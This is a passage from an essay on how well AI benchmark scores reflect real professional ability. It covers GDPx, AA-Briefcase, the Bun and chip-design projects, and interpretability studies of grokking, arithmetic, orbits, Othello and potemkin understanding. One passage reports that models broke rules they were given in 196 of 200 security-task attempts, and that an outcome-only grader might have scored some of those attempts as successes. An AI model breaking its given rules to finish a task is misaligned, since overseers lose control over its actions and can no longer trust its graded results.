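In one finance case, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts it needs among some 2,000 files. The default time limit is eight hours. Each model gets three attempts at a task, and its score is the average success rate. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the benchmark.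 Because all fields count equally, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored zero in law and finance, must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine fields.

The 12% is not the share of professional work that AI can do. Kan and colleagues explain that it takes expertise to write finance or security tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time and that are hard for the right reasons. The tasks were evidently meant partly to produce low scores, as were the puzzles in GENERAL365. The range of fields is also narrow, because SemiAnalysis chose those where it expects advanced AI to earn the most and left out others, such as insurance and government.

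The fall from 84.9% to 12% also doesn't measure how badly GDPval skills generalise. The 84.9% comes from an older model and counts every task on which its work was at least as good as a professional's. The 12% counts the tasks that the newer model completed from a set that people designed to defeat it.

It probably also matters that GDPval tasks supply the necessary details, while in GDPx the model has to look for them, as an employee would. One could measure the effect by giving models only the relevant files from the snack company deal. If they then succeeded, their weakness would be in finding information rather than in finance.

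AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks built from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes weaker models as overlooking relevant files or producing unusable results. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. They need to notice what matters in the information they have, and a benchmark that puts everything important in the prompt gives them little practice at that.

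The best model on AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. All-or-nothing scoring can make the work look worse than it is. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a perfect result on about 12% of tasks. The strict standard is fair for jobs where one mistake can ruin the outcome, such as overlooking a debt when buying a company, but less so for a draft report in which an editor can easily fix two omissions.

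Some of the low GDPx scores reflect refusals. Kan and colleagues say that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in security, biology and alignment (tests of whether a model behaves as intended). Tamindir reports that GPT-6 Astra comes first when these three fields are excluded. It also reports that models broke at least one of the rules they were given in 196 of 200 attempts at security tasks. A program that grades only the final result could have counted some of these attempts as successes, much as METR's tests would have done with GPT-5.6 Sol.

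Fourteen companies supplied the tasks, all of which Tamindir describes as start-ups that sell training data to AI developers. For example, Living Context provided the finance tasks, Chakra the legal ones and Datacurve the software engineering ones. The companies know these fields well, which is presumably why SemiAnalysis chose them, but a benchmark on which every model fails at law also helps to advertise legal training data. If developers buy similar tasks from the same companies, later scores will partly reflect practice on tasks like those in the test, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-3.

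### Useful results in finished products

Models that score low on long tasks can still be useful, because people can divide the work, check it and discard what fails. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, was originally written in the programming language Zig. Its port to another language, Rust, documented in July 2026, is a prominent example of a large project carried out with AI.

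The port is a far larger task than repairing a single bug, but it resembles a benchmark in that the old version defines what the new one should do, and existing tests can check whether it does. Developers can also train models directly to translate programs, as the gains in *MindForge* suggest. The port is therefore strong evidence that AI can do valuable work on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it can handle a project whose goal is unclear. Bun belongs to Anthropic, which sells coding models, and people are also more likely to publish accounts of successful ports than of abandoned ones.

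Chip design provides evidence from outside ordinary software. OpenAI used its models on Jalapeño, its first chip, and estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of standard circuit elements by about 13% in one part of the chip and 10% in another. It also worked with the chip maker AMD on a graphics processor that AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in a combined measure of power use, speed and area, and says AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

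These are the company's own figures, and the 14% is the best case. Still, a manufacturer has a strong reason not to put a faulty circuit into production, so AMD's decision is a more demanding test than most graders apply. The model used commercial design software to check that each rewritten circuit still behaved like the old one and to measure the improvement. With such a check, engineers can benefit from a model that succeeds only occasionally, so its average success rate on GDPx would understate its value to them.

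How much the chip results show about general ability depends on which models OpenAI used. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it modified the models, and that it is developing a special model for chip-design tools with the software company Synopsys. If the AMD work needed a model trained on circuits, it shows what training on a specific task can achieve. The early work on Jalapeño is more suggestive of transfer, because OpenAI began it in early 2025 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model released for general use, and reports that even this model found worthwhile improvements.

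## Tests of what a model has learned behind its scores

Studies of real work can show that a model does worse than its benchmark scores suggest, but they seldom show why. Researchers can learn more by examining a network's internal activations, or by training it on a new task that would be easy if it had learned the underlying rule. A model may get right answers from one rule that covers every case, or from many local rules that each cover a few. The two are hard to tell apart on familiar inputs, but local rules fail on unfamiliar ones.

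### From memorised sums to a rule

Training on a single measured task can teach a model a general rule. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on tables of simple mathematical operations and held back some of the entries for testing. In some runs, a network learned all the training entries but did no better than chance on the others. After much more training on the same data, its accuracy on the held-out entries rose to 100%. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

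Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Its task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 positions, so there were 12,769 possible sums. The trained network solved them by rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For the number a, the angle is w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
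2. It adds the two angles with identities from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right.
4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The sums wrap around because a full turn returns to the start. The network needs several frequencies because one barely separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. Adding the scores for k = 20 brings the right answer to 2 and the best wrong answer to 1.87. The original networks used three to eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

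Nanda and colleagues divide the training into three phases. During memorisation, the network stores the training answers, rather like Block's look-up machine. During circuit formation, it gradually builds the rotation method, and during cleanup it loses the stored answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that held-out accuracy jumps only during cleanup because the stored answers interfere with the rotation method until then. The network was therefore developing a general method before its test score rose much.

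These are toy networks, and their rule is general only in a narrow sense. It covers every sum on a clock with 113 positions, but *A Toy Model of Universality* points out that the rule is specific to modular addition. Networks trained with other settings can also reach the same score using different procedures for the same sums. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, so grokking's long delay seems to depend on training conditions.

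### Heuristics in language models' arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from scattered examples in text, not from a complete table of one operation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that the models they studied answer arithmetic problems with a collection of heuristics instead of a single algorithm. Individual neurons (the network's elementary units) respond to simple patterns and make matching answers more probable. One neuron, for example, responds when the answer lies between 4 and 6 and promotes outputs such as "5" and "005". For 47 + 38, one heuristic might promote answers in the eighties and another might promote answers that end in 5, and only 85 fits both. Combinations of such heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy.

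Later work makes the contrast with a rule less sharp. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represented numbers partly as positions on circles, and argued that the models added them using a version of the rotation method. That year, Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

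The rotation method also combines several clues, since no single frequency determines the answer. But it applies the same formula to every number, whereas a heuristic for answers between 4 and 6 covers only that range, and other ranges need their own heuristics. If the heuristics cover a range completely, a test within that range won't reveal any weakness. They become a problem when a sum fits none of them.

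### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Arithmetic has a known answer for every question, so it is natural to ask what happens when a network learns to predict observations instead. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, modelled their test on the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets in the 17th century because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

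F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The law applies to many problems besides orbits.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

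The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples. If the network had already been using forces to make its predictions, those examples should have been nearly enough, but its estimates for the remaining points were poor. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 simulated systems, a program searched for the formula that best described the network's estimates. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

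A search for a formula returns one even when the estimates are merely bad, so these formulas don't show that the network contains five strange laws. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues ran the search on estimates from a simple program that knew the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law every time. That program had an easier job than the network, since a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the network two force values from each test system, so that only the distance still varied within a system.

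They also tested three commercial reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other positions were mostly poor. All three could presumably state Newton's law, so at least part of the difficulty was recognising that it applied, as it was for Gick and Holyoak's readers with the tumour problem.

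### What one test of the orbit network can miss

A network may also contain a law in a form that a little fine-tuning doesn't bring out, or it may have failed to learn the law for a reason that is easy to fix. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found such a reason in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. To test how well it had learned this, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity. The match had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The network's map of space was so blurred that a circular orbit looked like a cloud, and a network can hardly calculate a force from inaccurate distances.

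Liu and colleagues then trained networks on simplified orbits with exact coordinates. They added noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use:

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

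A network given a long history of positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler did, but a network given only two positions needs the force to calculate how the motion is changing at that moment.

The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the force-based network, so a developer who chose by score would pick the one with the less precise representation of Newton's force. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but their probes don't test this.

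A probe also can't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. Vafa and colleagues raise this objection to probes in general, because many different quantities may be readable from the same internal numbers. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), for example, reports that language models can form a representation of an unfamiliar system from the text in their prompt and still do badly on tasks that require them to use it. Reasoning models did well on such tasks, though not perfectly.

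A probe can thus overestimate what a network is able to do, and a fine-tuning test can miss some of the information it contains. The fine-tuning test is more relevant to how broad an ability is, because it measures whether the network makes use of what it has learned.

### Equal scores at Othello

Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network to predict moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves and never showing them the board. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the networks to output the whole board, it often produced a board that had some wrong squares but still implied the right set of legal moves. The network had apparently learned to track the board just well enough to find legal moves, which its training had rewarded.

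In a further test, the networks had to judge whether there were more black or white pieces on the board. The table compares networks that had first learned to predict moves with networks of the same design that learned the new task from scratch:

| Network | Predicted moves that were legal | New task, from scratch | New task, after learning moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 75.5% | 79.2% |
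| LSTM | 99.6% | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 82.1% | 97.0% |

All five networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly, but the benefit on the new task ranged from 4 to 20 percentage points. Most of this difference was not visible in the original scores. The results also show that a network with a flawed representation of the board can still benefit greatly on a new task, at least when that task is about the same game.

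A test of internal knowledge would be most useful if it predicted which network transfers best. Vafa and colleagues report correlations between their test and performance on new tasks, but these come from few networks and leave out the direction. The RNN was the best of the five at treating different boards differently, but it gained the least.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Language models can also explain a rule without being able to follow it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. For example, somebody who thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The researchers use the term "keystone" for a set of questions that only a person with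 the right concept can answer correctly. If a model answers the keystone correctly but applies the concept wrongly, they call this a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the first test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

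The published rates need some care. Where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of errors, so that a rate of 1 means performance no better than chance:

| Test | Published rate | Actual share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging its own examples consistently | 0.22 | 11% |
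| Grading its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

The first three rows cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly. For the fourth row, a model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the small reasoning model o3-mini only 1.5%. But o3-mini was less consistent in the last test, which used questions derived from MMLU, and its verdict there was wrong about a third of the time.

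*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people can also define concepts they fail to apply, and that doubling the errors makes the rates look worse. It calls the test of self-consistency more interesting. The objection about people is strong. The physics students who took the Force Concept Inventory could recite Newton's third law and still answer that the truck exerts the greater force in a collision, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in humans. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no competent person would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks.

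Models that passed a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But that standard is demanding, since someone who is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

There seems to be no published replication with 2026 models. The rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and may have fallen considerably since.

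### Features behind the gains from reinforcement learning

The tests so far infer what a network has learned from its answers or by reading its internal numbers. Researchers can also change those numbers and see what happens. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used this method to look for the cause of the broad gains that Huan and colleagues had found. They trained copies of two Qwen models on the same mathematics problems as that study, one copy by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Then they searched for features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity:

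1. They trained a program called a sparse crosscoder to describe the activity in the middle layer of the different copies as combinations of a few features from a shared list.
2. For each of five question-answering benchmarks outside mathematics, they picked out the questions that the base model got wrong and the copy trained by reinforcement learning got right.
3. They calculated how much more active each feature was, on average, in the trained copy than in the base model on these questions.
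4. They kept the features with a large difference on all five benchmarks. This left 50 features in the model with 4 billion weights and 16 in the one with 7 billion.

Shi and colleagues then set these features to zero in the trained copies, and to a fixed high value in the base models. They also did this on two benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the features. The changes are in percentage points, with the smaller model first:

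| Benchmark | Features removed from the trained copy | Features amplified in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic, four options) | −24.5 and −24.0 | +23.3 and +24.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics, two options) | −17.6 and −11.8 | +28.2 and +32.9 |

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens a small set of features that control generalisation across tasks. Their experiment establishes that changing these features changes the answers, which a correlation could not establish, but it provides less evidence about why the answers change.

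The main problem is that Shi and colleagues scored the interventions only on questions that the base model had got wrong and the trained copy had got right. The trained copy therefore started at 100% and could only get worse, while the base model started at 0% and could only improve. PIQA questions have two options, so any change to the base model's answer made it correct. On LogiQA, an intervention that only made the base model guess at random would have raised its score to 25%, about what amplification achieved.

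Some results on the original five benchmarks are too high to be explained by guessing. On SciQ, a science benchmark with four options, amplification let the larger base model answer 55.6% of the selected questions correctly. But Shi and colleagues had used those same questions to choose which features to amplify. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would make the test more convincing. Including questions that the base model already got right would also help, by showing whether amplification made it get any of them wrong.

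Even a clean result wouldn't show that the features amount to a general ability to reason. Taking away a short-sighted pianist's glasses would make her play every unfamiliar piece worse from the score, and returning them would help, but the glasses aren't her musical skill. The features could similarly help a model settle on one of the listed options. The smaller base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, and 50.5% after reinforcement learning. The larger one fell slightly, from 77.6% to 76.1%. The smaller model's gain looks at least partly like learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

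Shi and colleagues also found that imitation created many features found only in the trained copy, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the base model's features. This fits the losses Huan and colleagues saw after imitation. In both experiments, though, the imitation copies trained with a much higher learning rate than the reinforcement learning copies, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

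### Whether people would pass

Kepler would have failed the orbit test, because he predicted the planets' motion extremely well but had no law of force to apply to other problems. Few people would say that he understood nothing about that motion. Most adults also do arithmetic with a mixture of remembered facts and tricks, such as adding 9 by adding 10 and subtracting 1. If relying on a collection of heuristics rules out understanding, then much of what people call understanding in each other doesn't count.

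Benny's errors were still more consistent than the model's. His rules for decimals were wrong, but he could state them, and a teacher who knew them could predict his next mistake. A model that writes a faulty rhyme and then recognises the fault has no such stable misconception, so a tester who finds one error is less able to predict where the next will occur. People contradict themselves too. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give people and models the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same chance to check their work.

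No one can run the feature test on a person, since that would mean adjusting a few dozen patterns in her brain while she answers questions. People don't require it of each other either, because they ordinarily judge understanding by what someone can do with a new problem. By that standard, Kepler's ellipses fall short because they don't explain the tides or the path of a cannonball, though they are good enough for predicting where Mars will be next month.
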